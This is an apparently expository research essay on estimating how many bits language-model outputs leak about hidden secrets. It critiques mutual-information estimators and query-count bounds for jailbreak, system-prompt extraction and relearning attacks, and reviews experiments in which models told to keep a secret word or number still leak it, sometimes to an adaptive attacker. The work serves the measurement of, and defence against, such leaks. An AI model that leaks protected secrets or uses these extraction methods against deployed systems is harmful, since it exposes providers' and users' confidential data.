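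If MINE as Tai used it were valid 99% of the time for every distribution, readings above the limit would occur in at most 4% of samples. They occur repeatedly, so they are not guaranteed lower bounds. The reading of 19.8 bits is below the limit, but it comes from the same procedure, so it has no guarantee either. The highest reading for the code also rose when the sample shrank from 164 problems to 50, as we would expect if the critic was memorising pairs.

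The true value depends on what the 164 problems represent, so none of this proves that it is below 19.8 bits. If they are the whole population, with each problem equally likely, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 164, or 7.4 bits, and the reading is far too high. If they are a sample from all the programming problems that someone might set, the two versions of the code could share hundreds of bits. Tai's upper limit on the entropy of the reference solutions, based on how far gzip can compress them, is about 2,500 bits.

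Tai takes a third view, in which the embeddings are continuous variables and log N is not a limit. But in one of the runs with 50 problems, the synonym edit left the embedding of the code exactly the same for 48 of them. Ozair and colleagues note that the mutual information of identical continuous variables is infinite. It is also infinite if only some of the pairs are exact copies. On Tai's view, the true value would therefore be infinite, and 19.8 bits would be far too low.

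The study does contain a lower bound that doesn't depend on MINE. Many HumanEval prompts include worked examples, and Tai recorded the type and sign of the expected results in up to three of them. This gave 34 patterns with an entropy of 3.2 bits. A simple program could read the pattern from the original prompt with an error rate of 3.0%, and from the edited prompt with an error rate of at most 3.7%. Fano's inequality converts each error rate into an upper limit on the uncertainty about the pattern that remains once the prompt is known. Subtracting both limits from the 3.2 bits shows that the two prompts share at least 2.4 bits of information about the type and sign of the expected results, if we take the frequencies of the patterns in the 164 problems as exact. This is a small part of all the information the prompts share.

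### Why a different formula doesn't remove this limit

Switching from InfoNCE to MINE or NWJ removes the ceiling set by batch size, but the limit set by the number of samples applies to every estimator. With 164 pairs, InfoNCE can't exceed 7.4 bits. MINE can go higher, but no value above 21.9 bits could be guaranteed without further assumptions.

Doubling the sample raises the limit by only two bits, so certifying a leak of 128 bits would take at least 1.5 × 10¹⁸ outputs. The theorem doesn't show that any method can reach the limit.

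McAllester and Stratos also ran an experiment in which the two limits come apart. They used Gaussian lists of 128 numbers and trained each estimator for 3,000 steps, with 128 new pairs at each step. These are their results in bits:

| Estimator | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| MINE | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| NWJ | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| Donsker-Varadhan | 14.8 | 89.4 |
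| Difference of entropies | 26.5 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE stops at 7 bits, the ceiling set by its batch size. Over all of training, each estimator used 384,000 pairs, for which the sample limit is 44.3 bits. In the last column, MINE, NWJ and Donsker-Varadhan are all above this limit but still far below the true value. An estimate can therefore be too high for the samples to guarantee and still be an underestimate. The researchers also chose each estimator's settings to bring it as close as possible to the known answer, so these results overstate how accurate the estimators would be if the answer were unknown.

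### Estimating a difference of entropies

The last row of the table is McAllester and Stratos's own proposal, which estimates the two entropies in H(S) − H(S|Y) separately. One model learns to predict the secret without the output, and another learns to predict it from the output. Each model's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true secret. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's.

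A cross-entropy is never lower than the corresponding entropy, and a sample can accurately measure even a large cross-entropy. Suppose the models never give any secret a probability below 2⁻²⁰⁰, so no secret can contribute more than 200 bits. Then 10,000 test samples measure the cross-entropy to within 3.3 bits with 99% confidence. A lower bound on entropy has no similar guarantee, because the sample can't show whether it missed a million values or 2¹²⁸.

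Subtracting one upper bound from another gives an estimate that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is too high if the model that works without the output is poor, and too low if the model that uses the output is poor. In the Gaussian experiment both errors were small, even when the researchers deliberately used models with the wrong shape of distribution.

They also tried the method on text, where nobody knows the true value. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, which share no information, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The training sets contained 68,348 pairs of articles and 160,239 pairs of sentences, which set sample limits of about 39 and 42 bits. Both estimates are plausible, but neither could be a guaranteed lower bound without some assumption about the text.

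The theorem assumes that the method must work for every distribution. In the example with the keys, an auditor who knew that the system drew each key at random from all 2¹²⁸ possibilities could rule out the list of a million. This is why the limit doesn't apply to planted secrets. An auditor without such knowledge has to justify any assumption about the distribution with evidence from outside the sample.

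Ozair and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by replacing the divergence in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They developed the resulting measure for training networks. Its value depends on how the user defines distance between data points and isn't in bits, so an auditor can't compare it with the entropy of a key.

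## Bits leaked per query in seven language models

Tai used MINE's readings only to compare one condition with another. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, converted their readings into the number of queries an attacker needs. A provider could use that number to limit each user's requests, so an error in the reading would make the safety limit wrong.

They studied seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks had three kinds of target:

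- the system prompt, which is the hidden text of instructions that a developer gives a model
- a harmful reply that the model should refuse to give (a jailbreak)
- an article that the researchers had made the model forget (relearning).

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only on jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful. The other attacks counted as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for similarity to the original. No attack could use more than 2,000 queries.

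Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how much the attacker could see. At the lowest level of disclosure, the attacker saw only the answer. At the other levels, the attacker also saw the model's visible reasoning, its token log-probabilities, or both. The secret was a binary label, success or failure, and the output was whatever the attacker saw after one query. The researchers trained the same kind of critic with three objectives, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, at a batch size of 32, and took the largest of the three estimates as the leakage.

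### Leakage and the number of queries

If doubling the leakage halves the number of queries needed, a plot of the two on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1. Kaneko and Baldwin compared adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to choose the next query, with non-adaptive attacks, which don't. The slopes in this table are averages over the targets tested for each model. The p-value is the smallest from any one target in a test of the hypothesis that the adaptive slope is exactly −1.

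| Model | Slope, adaptive | Smallest p-value, adaptive | Slope, non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

The adaptive slopes are all within 0.03 of −1. Kaneko and Baldwin write that every p-value was above 0.05, but they report 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One such value among 17 regressions is not surprising, and a slope of −1.03 is hardly different from −1 in practice. The non-adaptive slopes are much flatter, partly because an attack that ignores log-probabilities gains nothing when the provider reveals them.

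Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw log-probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who also saw the reasoning needed a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin put the extra leakage from log-probabilities or reasoning at about half a bit per query. Under the inverse relationship between leakage and the number of queries, going from 1,000 queries to 30 takes a 33-fold increase in leakage. An extra half bit produces that increase only if the answer alone leaks about 0.016 bits per query.

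The study's definition of success may explain part of this relationship. Kaneko and Baldwin calculate the label from the model's reply. For a jailbreak, anyone who sees the whole reply can run the moderation classifier on it, so the reply alone determines the label. The true mutual information then equals the entropy of the label at every level of disclosure. Log-probabilities can't add to it directly and can only help the attacker write queries that succeed more often.

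If each query succeeds independently with probability p, both the average number of queries needed, 1/p, and the entropy of the label depend only on p. The entropy is 0.011 bits for a success rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.081 bits for 1 in 100 and 0.21 bits for 1 in 30. When the number of queries is plotted against entropy on logarithmic scales, these points lie close to a line with a slope of −1.2, even though the attacker learns nothing from one query to the next. The measured slopes are closer to −1, so this model doesn't reproduce them exactly, but a slope in this range is weak evidence that attackers were combining leaked bits to recover a secret.

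### Did the 5-bit ceiling matter?

With 32 candidates, an InfoNCE estimate can't exceed 5 bits. A label with two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so this ceiling was well above the most that could leak. If the label is "success" half the time and the output reveals it completely, a perfect critic would give an estimate of 0.98 bits.

The cap on individual scores could still have lowered some InfoNCE readings, as it did for the key leaked in 1% of outputs. If only one query in a thousand succeeds and the output reveals the label, the mutual information is 0.0114 bits, but the highest possible InfoNCE reading is 0.0064 bits. MINE and NWJ have no such cap, so the cap would not have lowered the largest of the three readings.

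The study avoided the ceiling by measuring a small secret, so it did not measure how much the replies revealed about the hidden prompt itself. A reply that reproduces the entire system prompt gets the same label as one that barely passes the similarity test. A reply that reveals only a password from a long system prompt counts as a failure because most of the text is missing. If Kaneko and Baldwin had taken the prompt as the secret, InfoNCE with 32 candidates could not have measured the 6.64 bits in even two random digits of it.

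### Testing the formula on a yes-or-no secret

Kaneko and Baldwin's central claim is a minimum. For an attacker to be wrong with a probability of at most ε, they state, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I,

where I is the leakage per query in bits.

We can test this on a system that holds a yes-or-no secret, with both answers equally likely, and states it in every reply. The leakage is 1 bit. For ε = 1%, the formula gives log₂ 100 = 6.6, so the attacker should need seven queries, but a single query always reveals the secret.

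The mistake is in the proof's use of Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when a guess is rarely wrong. A yes-or-no secret starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. An attacker who is wrong 1% of the time can still have up to 0.08 bits left, so the queries must supply at least 0.92 bits in total. The proof instead requires them to supply log₂(1/ε) bits, which can be more than the secret contains.

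Researchers who study attacks on chips already had a correct version. De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, derive the minimum number of measurements for recovering a key of any length. For a key of one bit, their result is

N ≥ [1 − h(ε)] / I,

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For the system that states its secret, this gives 0.92, which means one query.

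The formula is also wrong for a leak that does need repeated queries. Suppose each reply gives the correct answer 64% of the time, independently of the others, and so leaks 0.057 bits. The formula puts the minimum at 116 queries. An attacker who keeps asking until one answer is eight ahead of the other is wrong just under 1% of the time and needs 28 queries on average. Even an attacker who must fix the number in advance can get similar accuracy from a majority vote over 69 replies. De Chérisey and colleagues' inequality gives the correct minimum, which is 17.

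Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead is a sequential probability ratio test. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test to argue that an attacker can reach their minimum number of queries but not improve on it by more than a constant factor. In doing so, they assume that the mutual information is about as large as the divergence between the replies for "yes" and the replies for "no". Here the divergence is 0.23 bits, four times the mutual information, so the attacker needs only about a quarter of the claimed minimum. The formula does correctly predict that, for a noisy leak, each halving of ε adds roughly the same number of queries.

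### The version for long secrets

For a secret with m equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version that follows correctly from Fano's inequality:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ m − 1] / I.

The attacker has to collect nearly all of the secret's entropy at a rate of at most I bits per query. For a random 128-bit key and ε = 1%, the numerator is 125.7 bits. For a yes-or-no secret it is slightly below zero, so this version gives no useful minimum. De Chérisey and colleagues' general inequality is slightly stricter and covers both cases. The minimums in the fourth column of this table come from that inequality with ε = 1%, rounded up to whole queries.

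| What each reply reveals | Leakage (bits per query) | log₂(1/ε)/I | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Queries actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no secret, outright | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A yes-or-no secret, right 64% of the time | 0.057 | 116 | 17 | 28 on average |
| A 128-bit key, in full | 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 128-bit key, one new bit per query | 1 | 7 | 127 | 128 |
| A 128-bit key, in full in 1% of replies | 1.28 | 6 | 99 | 459 |

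For ε = 1%, the long-secret version guarantees that log₂(1/ε)/I is a valid minimum number of queries if the secret has at least 7.7 bits, though for a long key this minimum can be far too low to be useful, as the fourth row shows. It can be too high for a yes-or-no secret such as the success label in the experiments, so the minimum that Kaneko and Baldwin plotted beside their results isn't valid. They report that no adaptive attack fell below it, but this doesn't confirm the theorem.

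The long-secret version also needs an assumption about how leaks add up. In the final version of their paper, Kaneko and Baldwin state that the replies must be independent once the secret is fixed, and must all follow the same distribution. They then calculate the total leakage by multiplying the leakage of one query by N. De Chérisey and colleagues show that, under independence, the total is at most that product and usually less. For example, the system that shows the first two digits of a PIN leaks 6.64 bits however many times someone asks. Overstating the total only lowers the minimum, so the minimum remains valid.

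An adaptive attacker can break the assumption in a more dangerous way. Suppose a system reveals a random two-digit code to anyone who asks, and gives a random 128-bit key to anyone who supplies the code. The code and the key contain 134.6 bits in total. No single query chosen in advance leaks more than 6.64 bits on average, because a guessed code is right only one time in a hundred. With I = 6.64, the long-secret formula gives a minimum of 20 queries, but an attacker who uses the first reply to write the second query learns both the code and the key in two. An auditor therefore has to measure what a query leaks to someone who has already seen the earlier replies.

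### An underestimated leak makes a system look safer

All of these calculations used the true leakage, but an auditor has only an estimate. Because the formulas divide by leakage, an estimate that is too low makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high.

Suppose a system prints a 128-bit key in every reply, and an auditor measures the leak with InfoNCE at a batch size of 32. The reading is 5 bits. The long-secret formula turns this into a minimum of 26 queries, so a provider who allows 20 per user would think the key is safe, even though the first query reveals it. The reading is a valid lower bound on the leakage, but the 26 queries are not a bound of any kind, because putting an underestimate of the leakage into the formula can raise the result above the number of queries an attacker needs.

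Guaranteeing that an attack needs at least a certain number of queries requires an upper bound on the leakage. De Chérisey and colleagues derive upper bounds for chips whose power measurements contain Gaussian noise. In one very noisy example, their method gives a minimum of 1.3 million measurements, and the best possible attack needs about 1.5 million. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) instead calculates the mutual information numerically to get tighter limits for chips that split their secrets into random parts. These calculations rely on a mathematical model of how the chip leaks, and an auditor who sees only a language model's replies has no comparable model.

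In hardware evaluation, *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* distinguishes mutual information, which describes the worst case of an adversary who knows the leakage distribution perfectly, from perceived information, an estimate biased by the evaluator's model. A critic's estimate has the same weakness, since an attacker may extract more information from the replies than the critic does. In *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, Cassiers pairs perceived information, a lower bound, with an upper bound called hypothetical information, and only the upper bound could support a limit on queries.

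*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, recommends using the leakage estimates, which it calls "conservative but still approximations", to set rate limits. The estimates are lower bounds, so they err toward understating leakage, whereas a conservative estimate for a rate limit would overstate it.

Even with the correct leakage, the choice of ε can mislead. Because ε is the attacker's chance of failure, a minimum calculated for ε = 1% applies to an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time. For the system that prints its key in 1% of replies, that minimum is 99 queries. A provider who allowed 98 would give each attacker a 63% chance of getting the key. To keep the chance below 10%, the provider has to set ε to 90%, which gives a minimum of 10 queries. The attacker needs 11 for a 10% chance, so the inequality is nearly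 exact in this case.

The same system has a maximal leakage of 121 bits and a mutual information of 1.28 bits. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) notes that mutual information can be smaller than maximal leakage by any factor. It does not settle whether maximal leakage is too cautious in practice or mutual information understates the danger.

### Why the largest of three readings isn't conservative

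The largest of the three readings can exceed the true leakage, because any single reading can be too high by chance and MINE's can be too high even on average. Kaneko and Baldwin call it conservative to take the largest, and write that this choice "preserves the lower-bound property". That would be correct, and the largest reading would be the closest, if no reading could exceed the true leakage.

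Suppose three estimates are each correct on average, vary independently and are as likely to be too high as too low. The largest is below the true value only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the largest is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, taking the largest would give an average leak of 0.085 bits for a system that leaks nothing. The estimates in the study came from the same data and the same kind of critic, so their errors were probably correlated and the bias smaller, though it disappears only if the three always agree.

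This bias matters most for weak leaks. With a true leakage of 0.02 bits and a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the largest of three independent estimates averages 0.06 bits. Dividing by 0.06 instead of 0.02 gives a third of the correct number of queries, which makes the system look less safe than it is and makes attacks less likely to fall below the plotted minimum.

An error in this direction doesn't guarantee that a rate limit is strict enough. All three estimators used the same critic design, so if that design misses a feature of the replies, all three readings will be too low, and choosing the largest can't correct for that. The auditor then doesn't know whether this error is larger or smaller than the one that inflates the reading.

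Averaging over several runs, as Kaneko and Baldwin did, removes the upward bias caused by picking the largest estimate only if the auditor averages each estimator's readings before picking. Averaging over many runs leaves little noise to affect the choice. If the auditor instead picks the largest reading in each run and then averages, the bias remains however many runs there are.

It is safer to choose the estimator on one set of pairs and calculate the reading on a fresh set, so that chance errors in the reading can't influence the choice. Alternatively, the auditor can calculate a lower confidence limit for each estimator and report the largest. For 95% confidence in the reported limit, each of the three limits needs a confidence of about 98.3%, so that the chances of error add up to no more than 5%. The auditor has to leave out MINE or replace it with its tangent-line version, because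 MINE's estimate is too high on average and its confidence limit can therefore be too high as well.

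## Secret words and secret numbers in a model's context: measuring large leaks by decoding them

An auditor who plants a secret can also measure the leak by trying to recover the secret from the output. Two groups did this in 2026 with recent language models. In one experiment, a reader chose between two candidates, which limits the measured leak to 1 bit. In the other, a decoder had to work out the whole secret, so the measured leak can be as large as the secret itself.

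### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". No story contained its secret word, but many were about it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

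A reader model, usually the same model that had written the stories, then read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Some readers favoured whichever story came first (DeepSeek V3.2 chose it 76% of the time), so Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders.

This two-way choice is the InfoNCE matching task with K = 2, so it can measure at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a reader is right with probability a, the remaining uncertainty about which story is right is at most h(a), the entropy of an event with that probability. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a leak of at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A system that copied a whole 128-bit key into its output would score 100%, or 1 bit, while one that copied only the first five bits would score 98.4%, because a false key shares those bits one time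 in 32 and the reader then has to guess.

The table converts the accuracies into bits this way. In the last two columns, the writer had a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image that someone could associate with the word.

| Writer | Accuracy, "do not reveal" | Bits | Accuracy, "actively hide" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
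| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

The table's largest leak in bits comes from the case where the reader was least accurate. When GPT-5.4 tried to hide its word, the reader picked the wrong story 91.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would nearly always give the right one. The models had written about subjects as far from the secret as possible. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 "actively hide" stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse" it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

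The stronger instruction did protect the exact word. In a separate test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the secret without seeing any candidates. Across all seven models, it succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Even if the reader had named every secret, the test could not have shown a large leak, because a secret drawn from a list of 15 words contains at most 3.9 bits.

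The p-values, mostly below 0.001, are too small because the test treats the 420 trials for each model as independent. Those trials reuse the same 15 stories, which make 105 pairs, each tested in two orders and with two target words. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket", so the number of independent observations is closer to 15 than to 420. The repeat experiments are better evidence. With 15 other nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the first four models in the table still scored between 60% and 70%, and GPT-5.4 again scored below chance, at 41%.

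Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the writer to focus on a second word instead of the secret and to mention neither. For Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while a reader looking for the decoy was right 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek shifted part of the way, and Sonnet hardly at all. In 75 trials where the reader had to name the word from these stories, it named the secret in 12 and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West conclude that a model writes toward one concept or the other. That may be true, but even if naming the secret and naming the decoy were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of no overlap.

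Every accuracy here also depends on the reader. DeepSeek matched 77.6% of its own stories and Opus matched 86.7% of them, which raises the certified leak from 0.23 to 0.43 bits. Short jokes show how much an untrained reader can miss. Holtzman and West report zero leakage from them, because the reader did no better than chance and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. But without a secret, Opus told a joke about a library all 15 times. A reader who had seen these examples would know that the joke about atoms meant there was a secret in the prompt.

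### Secret numbers in ordinary replies

Fairoze and colleagues trained their readers. In an experiment from April, they gave eight models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number, called it a secret code, and told the models never to reveal it. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4, and Grok 4.1 Fast. All eight refused every direct request for the code.

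The researchers then asked the models for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. For each model and length of number, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies for each secret and prompt. They trained small language models on 80% of the secrets to assign a probability to each of the ten digits in each position, using the replies. They used another 10% of the secrets for validation and the last 10% for testing.

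The decoders recovered single-digit secrets perfectly from six of the eight models. For two-digit secrets, they recovered every test secret from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% of the complete numbers from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 82% result required an adaptive attack, which first works out the leading digit and then asks for random numbers that start with it. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% for guessing.

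The table shows results for two-digit secrets from the five models with the most detailed figures. The third column is the decoder's average log-loss, which measures its remaining uncertainty about the secret. The last column is the 6.64 bits of information in a random two-digit number minus that loss.

| Model | Digits recovered | Remaining entropy (bits) | Leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 | 6.10 |
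| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 | 1.43 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano stayed close to 6.64 bits, at 6.52 and 6.62.

Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes mainly from avoidance, as in the stories written to hide a word. A model that lists random numbers tends to leave out the one it is protecting. Suppose it never writes the secret and picks evenly from the other 99 two-digit numbers. After ten replies of 25 numbers each, about eight of those 99 will be missing by chance, so the secret is one of about nine candidates and roughly 3 bits of uncertainty remain. After twenty replies, fewer than one other number will be missing on average. The decoder needs training because real models don't pick evenly.

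Replies can also reveal a secret number through text other than digits. In another test, the models had a single secret digit in their context while they answered 178 prompts taken from real conversations, and the researchers deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder still recovered the secret from Opus's replies 61% of the time. By the conversion explained below, Opus leaked at least 1.1 of the secret's 3.3 bits, leaving aside sampling error.

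### Why decoding has no batch ceiling

Let q(s|y) be the probability that the decoder gives to secret s after seeing output y. Its log-loss is the average of −log₂ q(s|y) for the true secrets. This average splits into two parts:

log-loss = H(S|Y) + average of D(p(s|y) ‖ q(s|y)).

The first part is the uncertainty that even a perfect decoder would have. The second is the divergence of the decoder's probabilities from the correct ones, which is never negative. The log-loss is therefore at least H(S|Y), and it follows that

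I(S;Y) ≥ H(S) − log-loss.

InfoNCE has almost the same form. It subtracts the critic's log-loss from log₂ K, because the critic starts with K equally likely candidates. A decoder for a random 128-bit key starts with 2¹²⁸ equally likely candidates, so the bound subtracts its log-loss from 128 instead of 6 or 7. The decoder doesn't have to list all those keys, because it can give a probability to the first character, then to the second given the first, and so on. The product is its probability for the whole key.

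This estimate is a lower bound because the secret is planted, so H(S) is known exactly. The only remaining error is in the decoder, and a bad decoder can only lower the estimate. The difference-of-entropies estimator described earlier also subtracts a log-loss, but it has to estimate H(S) with another model. It can overestimate H(S), and so its result can exceed the true leakage.

This explains how a decoder can recover every two-digit secret from Opus when 2.06 bits apparently remain. A log-loss of 2.06 bits corresponds to a probability of about 24% for the right number. If the other 99 numbers share the remaining 76%, each gets less than 1%, so the decoder's best guess is always right even though it isn't confident. (Fairoze and colleagues also picked the best prompt and decoder separately for each measure, so the two figures may come from different decoders.)

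Adding up the losses for separate digits can lower the reading further. Suppose a reply reveals only whether the secret's two digits are the same. This leaks 0.47 bits, but each digit on its own is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so a decoder that treats the digits separately gives a reading of zero.

### From an error rate to bits

If a decoder gives only its best guess and no probabilities, the auditor can use Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. Suppose there are m possible secrets and the guess is wrong with probability ε. Someone who has seen the output could learn the secret in two steps:

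1. They find out whether the guess is right. This has two possible answers, so it resolves at most h(ε) bits.
2. If the guess is right, they know the secret and nothing remains to learn. If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε, the secret is one of m − 1 others, so at most log₂(m − 1) bits remain.

Together these give

H(S|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(m − 1),

and the leak is at least H(S) minus the right-hand side. For m = 2 the last term disappears, which leaves the formula used for the stories.

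Suppose an auditor plants 100 random 128-bit keys and a decoder recovers all of them. The true error rate may not be zero, but if it were 2.95%, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be 0.9705¹⁰⁰, or 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.95%. The first step then leaves at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty and the second at most 0.0295 × 128 = 3.78 bits, so the system leaks at least 128 − 3.97 = 124 bits.

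InfoNCE can compare at most 100 candidates drawn from the same 100 pairs, so its reading can't exceed 6.64 bits. It would also be the same for a 20-bit secret to within a thousandth of a bit, whereas decoding easily tells the two apart:

| Test secrets, all recovered | Error rate below (95% confidence) | Certified leak, 20-bit secret | Certified leak, 128-bit secret | InfoNCE ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
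| 10 | 25.9% | 14.0 bits | 94.0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 2.95% | 19.2 bits | 124.0 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 19.9 bits | 127.6 bits | 10.0 bits |

Fano's inequality also gives a useful bound for the assistant that prints its key in 1% of outputs. With a decoder that is right 1% of the time, the lower bound is 1.20 bits, close to the actual leak of 1.28 bits. InfoNCE with 64 candidates gave only 0.06 bits. If the decoder's accuracy is estimated from 1,000 outputs, ten of which contain the key, the 95% lower confidence limit on the leak is about 0.65 bits.

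Fano's inequality fails for partial leaks. If every output shows the first 20 bits of a 128-bit key, the decoder will still almost never guess the whole key, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound. The log-loss bound gives the full 20 bits, because the decoder can spread its probability evenly over the 2¹⁰⁸ keys that remain.

The log-loss bound needs more data, however, because one confident mistake can raise the average loss without limit. To prevent this, the auditor can replace 1% of the decoder's probability with an even spread over all keys. This adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss and keeps the loss on any key below 134.7 bits. With 100 recovered keys, the auditor can then use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence limit for averages of bounded quantities, to certify 111 bits instead of 124.

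These figures are far above the sample limit, which is about 20.5 bits for 100 pairs. As explained earlier, that limit doesn't apply to planted secrets, and *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* allows for better bounds when the distribution is known. The 124-bit figure depends entirely on knowing the distribution. If the keys came from a random number generator with a 32-bit seed, each would have at most 32 bits of entropy. The decoder could still recover all 100 keys, and the auditor would then certify a leak of 124 bits, nearly four times that maximum.

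### Perceived information in hardware security

Engineers who test chips have used the log-loss bound for years under the name "perceived information". The evaluator records a chip's power consumption for many known secrets and trains a model to predict the secret from the recording. Perceived information is the entropy of the secret minus that model's log-loss. The evaluator usually controls the secret as well. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes the secret's distribution as simple, for example uniform, and chosen by the evaluator. Cassiers and his co-authors credit the idea of perceived information to Renauld and colleagues, and cite a later proof that perceived information never exceeds the mutual information, whatever the model.

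Ordinary classifier training already maximises this reading, because minimising log-loss is equivalent to maximising perceived information when there is enough data (*Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, 2025). The trained classifier is also a working attack. Cristiani, Lecomte and Maurine (2021), in *Revisiting Mutual Information Analysis*, point out that measuring a chip's leakage with MINE doesn't show an attacker how to retrieve the key, whereas a decoder trained on log-loss can in theory extract all the available information.

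Its companion, hypothetical information, scores a model against data that follow the model's own probabilities. Cassiers and his co-authors show that it is a less reliable upper bound than evaluators had hoped. It is an upper bound on average if the model is a table of observed frequencies, but for long recordings such a table needs an impractical amount of data. For other models, hypothetical information can be lower than even the perceived information.

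A proposed alternative is training information, which is perceived information calculated on the training data. For models that minimise log-loss, it is an upper limit on the perceived information that any model of the same design could reach. If a decoder gets 60 bits on its training data and 40 on fresh data, more training data could add at most 20 bits, though a decoder of a different design might extract more.

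Their results also suggest decoding a long key in pieces. For the neural networks they analyse, the amount of training data needed grows in proportion to the number of possible secrets. This is manageable for one byte, which has 256 possible values, but infeasible for a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸. If the key is random, its bytes are independent, so the lower bounds for the separate bytes add up to a lower bound for the whole key.

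### A classifier's confidence in itself

Gupta and colleagues apply log-loss to systems whose secret has only a few possible values. To estimate the leak, they take the log-loss of a classifier that knows only how common each value is and subtract the log-loss of one that sees the system's output. On artificial data with up to ten values and a known leak, their best version came within 0.3% of the secret's entropy without noise. At half the maximum noise, that version's error rose to 21% on one type of data, though another way of adjusting the probabilities kept it to 7%. MINE was the least accurate method on the systems that leaked.

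However, their formula for log-loss averages the entropy of the classifier's own predictions and ignores the true secret, so the result is not a lower bound on the leak. This entropy measures how sure the classifier is, not how often it is right. If a system leaks nothing about a yes-or-no secret and a classifier picks an answer at random with 99% confidence, the entropy of its predictions is 0.08 bits and the formula gives a leak of 0.92 bits. When scored on the true answers, the same classifier has a log-loss of 3.33 bits, which gives a valid lower bound of −2.33 bits.

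Gupta and colleagues therefore emphasize calibration, which adjusts the classifier's probabilities on separate data so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. They found that some calibrated versions still overestimated the leak in systems that were nearly or completely secure. If the auditor scores the true secrets instead, poor calibration can only lower the measured leak, and fixing it can recover some of the lost bits. For example, a decoder that is always right but only 24% confident could come close to the full 6.64 bits if the auditor sharpened its probabilities on validation data before the test.

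### What decoding costs the auditor

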